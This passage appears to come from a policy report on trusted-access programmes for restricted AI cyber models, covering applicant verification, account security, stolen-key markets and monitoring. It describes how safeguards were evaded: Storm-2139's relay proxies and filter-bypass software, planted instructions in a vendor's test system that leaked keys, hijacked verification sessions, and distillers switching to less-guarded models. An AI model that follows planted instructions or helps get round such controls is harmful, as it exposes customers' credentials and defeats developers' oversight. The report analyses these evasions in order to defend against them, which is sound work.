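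| Government red team | The team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that each test is authorised; and one of certified members, public work or a redacted internal test report |

Critical infrastructure operators with an in-house team also need their listing in the sector's registry.

When any one item of evidence is enough, the requirement is only as strict as the easiest item to provide. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation, which requires assessment by an outside body, or with a CVE credit, which may rest on one reported flaw. An in-house team can demonstrate its skill with a report that it wrote and redacted itself. A reviewer can still ask for more evidence.

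Most of this evidence concerns affiliation and competence. The item closest to evidence of intent is the applicant's own confirmation that tests are authorised. Requiring a company to have been registered for at least a year excludes one formed last month to apply, but it does not reveal who owns an older company.

### Independent evidence and attestation

Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For some items, Anthropic accepts the applicant's own website, including a page describing the applicant's testing services. An issuer's directory is better evidence than any of these because the applicant cannot edit it.

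Anthropic relies on attestation for security controls, meaning that the organisation states it has them. A Red Team applicant attests to phishing-resistant authentication, accounts on the company's domain, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce some of its requirements afterwards. Its Console, where API customers manage their accounts, keeps a workspace inactive until certain settings are right. But Anthropic cannot easily tell from a request whether the laptop that sent it belongs to the company, or whether anyone checked the employee's background.

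An attestation still has some value, because it makes a careless firm read the requirements and a false one gives the developer a clear reason to end access. But it is close to useless for finding liars, since a front company can attest to every requirement. A developer could improve on it with little extra work by asking a random sample of approved organisations for proof, such as a dated policy or a short video call with whoever manages the devices.

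### Two days or two weeks

Anthropic replaced its single target of seven business days with targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. Under the earlier October rules, reviewers placed each applicant in the highest tier that the evidence supported. With the new targets, people who need only defensive help no longer wait as long as people who want to write exploits.

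Two days is enough for an automated identity check and a quick reading of the application, but it leaves little time for a client to return a call. The number of applicants also limits how long reviewers can spend on each one. If 10,000 people applied, spending 30 minutes on each application would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. Spending five minutes on each would take about 830 hours.

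A longer wait improves verification only if reviewers spend the time examining the applicant. Anthropic says Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand. Time in a queue adds no scrutiny, and it delays defenders. A company may need to know within days whether attackers can exploit a newly published flaw.

OpenAI wants to automate more of these decisions over time. This makes sense for identity, which is a matter of fact that can be checked the same way for everyone. Intent is harder to judge automatically because there is no comparable signal. Human reviewers are probably worth paying for mainly when they look outside the application, by calling a client or asking a certified tester whether they really work for the firm. Reviewers who only read the form may do no better than software.

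### What better checks buy

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are malicious, a base rate of 0.2%. The checks stop 16 of the 20 and wrongly reject 5% of the other 9,980. The developer then turns away 499 legitimate applicants and approves 9,481, along with 4 malicious ones.

The malicious share falls from 1 in 500 applicants to about 1 in 2,370 approved users. Of the 515 people rejected, 499 (about 97%) are innocent, so rejection is poor evidence that someone is an attacker when attackers are this rare.

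The next table changes the assumptions. All the figures are invented.

| Checks | Malicious approved | Legitimate approved | Legitimate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9,980 | 0 |
| Stop 80% of malicious applicants, reject 5% of legitimate ones | 4 | 9,481 | 499 |
| Stop 95%, reject 5% | 1 | 9,481 | 499 |
| Stop 80%, reject 1% | 4 | 9,880 | 100 |
| Stop 95%, reject 15% | 1 | 8,483 | 1,497 |
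| Stop 80%, reject 5%, then review every rejection by hand, restoring 90% of the legitimate applicants and 2 of the malicious ones | 6 | 9,930 | 50 |
| Stop 80%, reject 5%, with 200 malicious applicants instead of 20 | 40 | 9,310 | 490 |

A developer might cut wrongful rejections from 5% to 1% with clearer instructions and better cameras, which would admit 399 more defenders and no more attackers. Making the check stricter, as in the row with 15% rejections, keeps out three more attackers but also 998 more defenders.

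Whether the stricter check is better depends on the tier. In a low tier, where the model still refuses the most dangerous requests, access for 998 defenders is probably worth more than the added protection. For access to power-grid attack capabilities, the stricter check looks better because there are few applicants and each attacker could do great damage. A programme should not assume that its base rate will stay low, because a more capable model may attract more attackers, and the same check would then approve ten times as many, as the last row shows.

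These figures are for one attempt per applicant, but Anthropic's rejected applicants can try again after a week. If a malicious applicant had a 20% chance of passing each time, independently of earlier attempts, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. About 13 of the 20 would pass. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because an applicant whose story was weak the first time still has a weak story a week later. A developer can make them even less independent by comparing each application with the applicant's previous ones and asking about anything that has changed.

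### OpenAI's verification fault

Approved users can also lose access through an error in the verification system. On 19 August 2026, nine days after OpenAI introduced its Blue and Red tiers, people with Daybreak Blue began to report that their access had disappeared, several of them in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. A reply posted there for the company attributed the loss to a technical issue affecting a "limited set of users", who would have to verify again.

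OpenAI says on its help page that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It called the fault its own error and apologised. Those affected had to reapply under current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Some users reported that reapplying failed. One said they lost access after more than a month in OpenAI's trusted access programme, then failed the new check. Others wrote that the system locked them out after three attempts. OpenAI has confirmed the fault but not these individual reports.

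In its explanation, OpenAI didn't say whether the fault had let people in without a valid check or had damaged the records of people who had passed. If it let people in, removing access was the right response, and the number of accounts involved would matter in judging the programme. If it damaged good records, the removals disrupted defenders' work with no gain in security. A developer that keeps a dated record of each check and its result can tell these cases apart quickly and recheck only the accounts in doubt.

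The episode also shows the drawback of decisions that nobody can reverse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification, which also stops impostors from talking them into it. Anthropic invites people to contact it if they have used up their verification attempts, and it can look at the records Persona holds when it reviews an appeal. Appeals are probably safer if a separate team reviews the original evidence, as in the manual review row of the table, although appeals in that example still let in two more attackers.

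### Forged documents and synthetic faces

The US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally provides some evidence of how often remote identity checks fail. It tested commercial systems, with separate tests for checking the document, matching a face to the document, and detecting fake faces.

Document checking had the weakest results. The testers used real identity documents from Maryland and California, and fraudulent ones supplied with the help of a law enforcement laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many real ones. Only one system met both minimums. Another rejected 0.6% of real documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. The worst rejected more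 than 97% of real documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

After testing 12 systems in an earlier round, the US Department of Homeland Security recommended choosing ones with error rates below 10%, and US digital identity guidelines now include that advice (Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*).

Matching a selfie to the photograph on a document worked much better. The department tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the minimum standards. Impostors demographically similar to the real owner were harder to catch, and the median system's error rate was 11 times higher for them. Only seven systems kept that rate acceptable, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof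 attacks divide the field*.

Systems for detecting fake faces varied widely in tests. Three of the six systems that ask the user to do something met the minimum standard for catching fakes, as did one of the 12 that only analyse the image. That one missed 1.7% of the fakes and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). One of the interactive systems caught every fake but rejected about 6% of real users. The tests used fakes presented to a camera, so they are weaker evidence about detecting wholly synthetic video.

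The three parts protect against different frauds, so a good score in one does not make up for a bad score in another. If a forged document carries the forger's own photograph, the face will be real and will match the photograph, so only the document check can catch the forgery.

In the example of 10,000 applicants, if all 20 malicious applicants used forged documents, the system that accepts 13.8% of fakes would let through about three of them and wrongly reject about 60 legitimate applicants. That is better than the original example. But if ten of the 20 used their own genuine documents, all ten would pass, along with one or two of the forgers, for a total of about 11. A good document checker alone would therefore stop 80% of malicious applicants only if nearly all of them lied about who they are.

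The organisers did not name the vendors in the document test, so the results don't show how the service Anthropic uses would have scored. The test also covered documents from only two US states, while a worldwide programme has to check passports and national identity cards from many countries.

Forgery is also becoming easier. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) lists cases in which AI-generated documents passed automated KYC checks. One seller pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 such documents worldwide. North Korea's Kimsuky group reportedly used AI to forge South Korean military identity cards for targeted phishing against people in the defence sector. In an Indian survey, 69% of organisations considered their own KYC systems inadequate against AI-generated documents, though this measures their confidence, not how often they were deceived. Singapore's financial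 regulator has warned that criminals can open accounts by combining forged documents with altered or synthetic faces (*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, 2026).

Anthropic's requirement for a physical document is a sensible response to this, because a convincing card is harder to forge than an image of one. But the system still judges the card through a phone camera, and most of the tested document checkers did badly in that setting.

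### An experiment with anonymous companies

The best evidence on checking organisations comes from finance. International rules require that companies be traceable to the people who really control them. In practice, this depends on whether corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients, ask for identification.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies ask customers to prove their identity. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 of these providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company confidentially, and most asked which identity documents they would need. The researchers randomly varied the emails. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions suggested a risk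 of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the rules or penalties, or offered extra money for secrecy.

Of the providers' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of a government photo document), and 22% asked for no identification. Answering an earlier enquiry, one provider had explained that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

The researchers also calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without requiring any identification. They divided 1 by the share of all enquiries that led to such an offer. In the international sample that share was 8.4%, so the average was about 12 providers. It was 25 in tax havens but only 8 in developed countries, the reverse of what most people would have guessed.

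Obvious warning signs made little difference. In the international sample, a government procurement worker from a highly corrupt country had to approach about 11 providers, the same as the baseline customer. Signs of terrorist financing raised the number to 18.5, but providers who replied to those emails were less likely to ask for identification.

About half of the international enquiries got no answer, mostly for reasons other than suspicion of the customer. When the researchers sent a harmless question to the providers that had never replied, more than 90% ignored that too.

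A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, although many governments had tightened their rules. Findley and colleagues report that the share of enquiries leading to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers treat the comparison as tentative because the pool of providers had changed between the rounds.

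The original researchers then created 12 real shell companies and asked roughly 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for them. The customer's risk made almost no difference to the banks' willingness to do so (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). For riskier customers, banks tended to accept or reject outright when they should have asked more questions. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that these had to identify the company's real owner, so any representative's papers would have been enough.

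A developer that checks a company's registration and the passport of whoever fills in the form has the same gap. At least for the higher tiers, it could also ask who owns or controls the company and check those people.

The comparison with AI developers has limits. The first experiment measured what providers asked for, not whether they could spot a forgery, and some of these firms make their money by setting up companies cheaply. An AI developer has far more to lose if a customer turns out to be an attacker. But it also earns money from the customers it approves, and its reviewers face the same temptation to assume an applicant is safe because the form is complete.

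Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered the researchers a shell company without requiring identification. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* concludes that compliance seems to depend on how vigilantly governments regulate and audit providers. A developer could similarly audit its reviewers by sending them fictitious applications with different warning signs and recording which ones they question.

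### Whether checks stop determined attackers

Some object that a determined attacker will pass verification anyway, so the checks mostly inconvenience honest people. The usual reply is that checks still make access harder to get, create a record and deter some attackers.

The cost that verification adds for an attacker depends heavily on the tier. Setting up a shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and forged documents are on sale. That might deter a bored teenager, but a ransomware gang could easily afford it. The Red Team requirements for a small testing firm are much more expensive to fake, because the company must be at least a year old and have two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A hostile government could still meet them. Added cost is also a stronger deterrent to schemes that need many accounts, such as copying a model through fraudulent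 customers, than to someone who needs only one.

Identity checks do not stop people who apply with their own documents and later misuse their access, but the checks do let the developer give investigators a verified name. They are less useful to investigators when the applicant used a stolen identity, because the records then lead to the victim. If the applicant was a company whose owners are hard to trace, the records may identify only the company.

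In the shell-company experiment, when emails to US providers mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the national tax authority, enforces disclosure, the share of enquiries that led to an offer without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Most of the providers who changed their behaviour seem to have stopped replying, and few asked for documents instead. Outside the US, mentioning penalties from the international standard-setter had no statistically significant effect. The subjects were businesses, not criminals, but the results fit the idea that people are deterred by an authority that can take action against them.

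The reply therefore holds for opportunists and people with careers to lose, but is weak for well-funded groups beyond the reach of the law. In the example of 10,000 applicants, the four attackers who get through are unlikely to be a random sample of the 20, because the checks remove the careless and the poor first. If those four would have caused half the harm, stopping 80% of the attackers prevents only half of it. Identity checks may still be worth the money. At Wybitul's figure of less than two dollars a check, screening all 10,000 applicants would cost under $20,000, or under $1,250 for each of the 16 attackers stopped. This excludes reviewers' time and the work lost by the 499 people wrongly rejected.

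## Protecting approved accounts from theft, sharing and resale

Someone who could not pass a programme's checks can still gain access through an approved user's account. The table lists six ways to do this, with the main control for each and its weak point.

| How an outsider gets in | Main control | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks a user into signing in on a fake page | Hardware security key | A weaker second sign-in method |
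| Copies a signed-in session from an infected device | Managed devices with malware protection | New malware, or work done on a personal laptop |
| Poses as an owner who has lost their sign-in | Recovery delay that support staff cannot waive | A stolen recovery key, if the owner does not notice in time |
| Finds or steals an API key | Short-lived keys or none, plus a network allowlist | Control of the machine that fetches new keys |
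| Uses a key that colleagues share | A separate identity for each person and program | Colleagues who share anyway |
| Buys access from a reseller | A ban on serving customers without approval | A willing seller with a genuine account |

### Fake pages, recovery and stolen sessions

A phishing site can get around codes sent to a phone by passing the victim's password and code straight to the real service. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes Tycoon 2FA, a service that sold criminals phishing tools that get past multi-factor sign-in. It had an estimated 96,000 victims between 2023 and early 2026, when Microsoft, Europol and other police forces seized 330 of its domains.

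A hardware security key closes this gap because it responds only to the genuine site. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use one, and existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The key must have current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for sign-in, and must prove which model it is during registration. The secret it holds must also be impossible to copy. A passkey (a similar secret) stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count.

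Users need two sign-in methods, though, and the second can be an ordinary passkey. If that passkey syncs between devices, a thief who breaks into the user's password manager may not need the hardware key. The published rule also excludes organisations, which go through separate onboarding. Since Daybreak Red is almost entirely for organisations, the rule mainly protects the lower tier.

A thief can also claim to be the owner and ask for the account back. An OpenAI user who has lost every sign-in method must enter a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot shorten the wait, reset the password or add a sign-in method. Owners who also lose their recovery keys may lose the account for good. The delay protects an owner only if they notice the recovery attempt within 48 hours, and they could miss it over a weekend.

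None of this helps once malware is on the user's device. After sign-in, a browser or app keeps a session token so the user does not have to sign in for every request, and a thief who copies the token can often skip the sign-in. This kind of malware is common. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 Windows devices infected with one credential stealer, Lumma, between March and May 2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes websites that offered discounted access to leading AI models and persuaded visitors to install a program disguised as Claude Code or another coding tool. The program collected every credential and active session on the device. When a victim's account was reset, the program sent the new session to the attacker too, so the owner has to clean the device before resetting the account.

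Thieves can steal a session during the identity check itself. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group that sent victims to lookalike verification sites, which relayed the real process in the background. The victims verified themselves with genuine documents and their own faces, and the group captured the verified session. OpenAI requires individuals to finish setting up account security before they start identity verification. That order should help against this attack if the real site also requires the hardware key during verification, because the key will not work on a lookalike address.

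### How long a stolen key lasts

A person has to touch a hardware key to use it, so programs usually present an API key instead. A Daybreak customer who uses OpenAI's API sends a key from an approved project, and the hardware-key rule for individuals does not protect that API key.

The simplest precaution is to make keys expire. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, customers can choose a key's lifetime when they create it, from three hours to forever, and an organisation can set a maximum. The Cyber Verification Program has stricter rules for Defense Access. Until 15 December 2026, API keys must expire within seven days. From that date, the program allows no API keys in the Console and requires phishing-resistant authentication instead of accepting any multi-factor sign-in.

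One Anthropic help page gives two different rules on keys for the two higher tiers. The application instructions ask organisations to attest that they replace keys at least every seven days. The Console setup instructions say that keys must be off, and a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements. The second rule applies to Console customers, because the software enforces it whatever the organisation has attested. It would also be odd for Anthropic to permit keys in Red Team Access when it is about to ban them in the tier below. The seven-day wording may be left over from earlier rules, or it may cover customers who reach Claude through other platforms.

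Limiting keys to seven days shortens the time a thief can use a stolen one. If a key lasts *L* days and a thief copies it at a random moment in its life, it will keep working for another *L*/2 days on average. That is 3.5 days for a seven-day key and about six months for a one-year key.

This assumes that nobody notices the theft and revokes the key, and that the key is stolen at a random moment. If a programmer publishes a new key by mistake and a scanner finds it within the hour, the thief gets almost the full seven days, but a key found in an old copy of the code has probably expired.

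Suppose instead that the thief controls the machine that fetches new keys. Each time the machine gets a new key, the thief gets it too. The thief keeps access until someone cleans the machine and the last copied key expires. The figures below illustrate this with a machine that stays infected for 30 days and an owner who never revokes a key.

| Lifetime of each key | Average access with one copied key | Average access with control of the machine for 30 days |
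|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 days and 30 minutes |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 30.25 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 33.5 days |
| 1 year | About 6 months | About 7 months |

Shortening a key's lifetime from a year to an hour cuts a thief's access from months to minutes if the thief has only copied the key. A thief who has infected the user's machine has access for at least 30 days whatever the key's lifetime, and a shorter lifetime then helps only with the clean-up afterwards.

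Short key lifetimes also make a long campaign more work. A seven-day key copied at a random time has 3.5 days left on average, so a thief would need about nine of them, one after another, to run for 30 days. A single yearly key would usually last the whole month. But 3.5 days is still a long time for an attacker with AI agents. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

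### Replacing stored keys

Anthropic wants customers to move from API keys to Workload Identity Federation. A workload is a program that runs by itself, such as a nightly scan of a company's code. The company's cloud provider, or another identity service it already uses, gives the program a signed statement identifying it. The program sends this statement to Anthropic, which checks it against rules the customer has set and returns a short-lived access token. The program fetches a new token before the old one expires, so there is no long-lived Claude key for a programmer to leave in public code.

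Each workload gets its own service account, an identity for a program instead of a person. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, the audit log records every request under that account. With a shared key, an investigator may be able to tell only that someone in the company sent the request.

The weak point is then whatever proves the program's identity. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain, such as a permanent cloud password that can generate the signed statements, can undermine the arrangement. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly offers short-term keys to customers who use Claude through its platform. These keys last 12 hours by default, but the customer creates them from its AWS credentials, so a thief with those credentials and the right permissions can create more.

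Attackers already target the credentials that programs use to sign in. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI hacking framework, ARTEX, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for applications' secrets. AI agents then acted as those applications inside the victims' organisations. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes a September case in which attackers took over service principals, the identities that Microsoft's Azure cloud gives to programs, and used them to explore the victims' systems, delete resources and get further credentials. Neither attack targeted a restricted AI model, but a company whose programs sign in to Claude through a cloud identity depends on that identity being secure.

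Federation is still a clear improvement for most customers because it removes the keys that people most often leak by accident. It adds little protection for a company whose cloud account an attacker already controls.

### Networks, devices and workspaces

A developer can also limit where a credential works by using a network allowlist, which blocks requests from any internet address the customer has not registered. Someone who finds a key in a phone app, for example, could not use it from home. OpenAI requires allowlisting for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic offers it as an option.

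An allowlist fails if the attacker can send requests from inside the approved network. Many companies route their AI traffic through a gateway, a server that holds the keys for several models and forwards requests from the company's programs. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed gateways running LiteLLM, a popular gateway program. The intruders stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. An intruder who controls such a gateway has both the keys and an approved address. A company with access to a restricted model should probably give that model its own gateway that can't be reached from the internet.

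Device rules address the risk of infected laptops. Red Team applicants attest to limits on outgoing connections, which can stop malware from sending a stolen session to an attacker. Specialized Access adds malware protection and single sign-on, so staff use one company login that an administrator can disable. Defense Access requires neither managed devices nor network limits, although it includes Mythos models. This is a reasonable concession to volunteers and small firms if the tier's other safeguards work.

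Dedicated workspaces reduce the number of credentials that give restricted access. In the Claude Console, an administrator can switch the programme on for chosen workspaces, but not the default one. OpenAI likewise excludes default API projects, and only an organisation owner can switch Daybreak on for another project. Suppose a company has 40 active keys and only two belong to an approved project. A thief who finds one at random has a 5% chance of getting restricted access, because standard safeguards still apply to the other 38.

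Giving each user a separate identity helps with careless sharing. Anthropic's personal keys act as one named user and stop working when that person leaves the organisation. Anthropic advises customers to replace its older workspace keys, which aren't tied to a particular user and keep working after their creator leaves. A colleague can still borrow a personal key, but the log then attributes the use to the key's owner, who has a reason to object.

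### The Storm-2139 case

The best-documented case of outsiders using approved accounts concerns Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) calls it a "Limited Access service", meaning customers had to meet Microsoft's criteria to use it. Microsoft gave full control over content filters only to trusted customers it had approved for that. This was an early form of trusted access, although the harm at issue was abusive imagery rather than hacking or biology.

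In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from paying customers (Paganini, 2025, *Microsoft took legal action against crooks*). The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had found customers' credentials in public sources. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides its members into creators, who wrote tools; providers, who adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels; and users, who generated images.

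The group's main tool was a reverse proxy, a relay server that forwarded users' requests to Azure with a stolen key attached. Users needed no Azure account and never saw the key. Microsoft alleges that the group also used software to get round the company's filters, and that group members made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Some of the relays also gave access to other companies' AI services, and one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

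Three of the users in the complaint gained unlawful access but do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so content filters probably would not have stopped them. An outsider who sends ordinary requests with a stolen key is hard to distinguish from the key's owner, and account-level monitoring is needed to tell them apart.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. After the case was unsealed in January 2025, some members responded by emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. One member claimed in an email that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but the sender had a grudge, so the figure is weak evidence of the network's size.

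In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. It said it was preparing criminal referrals in the US and abroad.

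The known outcome is modest. In its list of operations, with entries up to June 2026, Microsoft says the court-ordered seizures cut off the group's revenue, but it mentions no arrest or judgment. Microsoft reports arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another in the same list, so it would probably have included any in this case too.

The case matters for access programmes because Microsoft's care in choosing customers made no difference once a customer left a key in public. The lawsuit disrupted one group, but the trade in stolen AI access continued and was much larger by 2026.

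### Markets in stolen AI access

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 describes a supply chain for stolen credentials. Some criminals collect API keys and session tokens, brokers buy them, and resellers use each key until its allowance runs out, then switch to the next. An attacker can sell a stolen key or use it to run AI at the victim's expense, with the activity recorded under the victim's name.

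Criminals collect credentials on a large scale. One French-speaking criminal, linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for secrets left in the code. A second system gathered GitHub access tokens. The criminal's software tested what it found and sorted the results into more than 100 types.

In the same set of intrusions, attackers stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for roughly three weeks. They used it to attack a French retail chain, probe an identity service and work on a shop for stolen card details. Anthropic's current rule for Defense Access, under which keys expire after seven days, would have cut them off at least two weeks earlier unless they could fetch replacement keys.

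A French-speaking hacktivist operated for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist searched public software containers (packaged programs that anyone can download) for keys, tested them and rotated among those that worked, which mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. The 42 targets were European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and the hacktivist got into at least 14 of them. Keys that expired sooner would have made the attacks harder, but someone with an automatic supply of fresh keys could have carried on.

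A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but passed the requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole the buyers' real Anthropic credentials, which it then sold to other resellers. An approved researcher who tries a discount service at home could lose a privileged account this way, so training for approved users should cover this risk.

Anthropic says that the keys in these cases came from customers' systems and that the attackers never broke into its own. It also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models during the period. This is only weak evidence that access controls on restricted models work, because Mythos had few users then and thieves had plenty of ordinary keys to choose from. A separate case of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview was linked to a contractor, which makes it an insider problem.

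Anthropic reports that groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The group behind the lookalike verification sites planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test system, which made it expose production keys from several AI providers. The group then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated aim was to reach a pre-release Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. The stolen keys worked for generally available models, which suggests that requiring separate approval for the restricted model limited the damage.

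### Resellers and model copying

Companies have evaded account rules on a much larger scale than these criminals. They did it for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is standard when the stronger model's owner agrees, but Anthropic does not allow it and does not offer Claude in China. In its September report, Anthropic attributes a series of covert campaigns to Chinese AI developers.

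| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one pool; over 3,500 in use at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in a ten-day campaign |
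| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Together these total about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it names. It says it has high confidence in them, but only Anthropic has the full logs, so outsiders can judge the overall pattern better than how much each company is to blame.

The accounts came mostly from proxy services called transfer stations. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, add stolen API keys, and sell the combined capacity to people Anthropic would turn away. The operators of Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Some accounts in the second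 pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning accounts used by one customer can therefore disrupt other customers, but the service can replace the banned accounts.

Spreading the work over many accounts makes each one look ordinary. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges over three months come to about 46 per account per day, if the network stayed the same size throughout. One engineer with a coding assistant could easily generate that many. A per-account limit tight enough to stop Moonshot would have hit many honest customers first.

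Moonshot also used Claude to answer its own customers, forwarding almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic assesses as probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Checks on whoever opened the Claude account would have revealed nothing about this user.

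A developer can obtain a model's answers without having an account. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company to run a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the exchanges. The shell company had no visible link to MiniMax, so a check of the company register would not have revealed its owner.

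Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them as a group. If it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require identity verification, and it bans accounts that fail. Verification should be expensive for the transfer stations, because an operator with 5,000 invented customers needs 5,000 real people or convincing forgeries. But the same report describes criminals who automated identity checks on other online services and stockpiled the verified accounts, so the expense won't deter everyone.

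Tighter controls on one model can also lead copiers to switch to another. Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then moved to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

The campaigns show that checking email addresses and payment cards and banning single accounts do not stop a well-funded, determined company. They are much weaker evidence about programmes that require a physical identity document and a hardware key, because the copiers used generally available models. Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but its evidence ends in August, two months before it opened Mythos models to individual applicants for Defense Access. Copying a model takes millions of exchanges,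 so a cap on use and a strict check on each account would make copying through such a programme slow and expensive.

An attacker who needs only one account may find it cheapest to rent one from an approved user. The seller can sign in with genuine credentials, using the hardware key and a managed laptop inside the approved network, and pass on the attacker's requests by hand or through a relay. Network allowlists and named accounts still make the sale riskier, because the seller has to route the traffic through their employer's systems under their own name. They do not help if the whole organisation is complicit, as MiniMax's shell company would have been.

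## Monitoring approved accounts and withdrawing access

A rented account passes both the identity check and the sign-in controls, but the renter's requests may still look suspicious. A developer can notice such requests by monitoring the account, then narrow or withdraw its access.

### From a request to a decision

Monitoring starts with a log of each request and answer, with the account, the time and the network address. Safeguard classifiers score the content, often while the model is still answering. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one kind of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that volume, each check has to use little compute. The security company NeuralTrust describes a two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity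 or biology and a slower reasoning model checks whether an answer breaks the rules.

A high score can trigger an immediate response. Anthropic's system can add instructions that steer Claude away from a harmful answer, or stop the answer altogether. OpenAI's can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model.

Lower scores matter only in combination. Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction, then looks for worrying patterns across an account's summaries. Its investigators also look for sudden spikes in activity and compare their findings with outside reports and hacker forums. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations, though its reported tests concern self-harm and violence.

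The same person may use several accounts, so investigators also look for links between them, such as a shared payment card or network address. Anthropic found that one reseller's account used the same proxy servers as a group it had already banned, and connected the two.

If the combined evidence looks serious enough, an analyst examines the account. The developer can then leave it alone, warn the user, narrow what the account can do, suspend it or close it.

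### Why single requests mislead

A system administrator and an attacker might both ask a model which software a server is running, how to test that version for a known flaw, and how to run the test on a list of addresses. They differ in whose addresses are on the list and what they do next.

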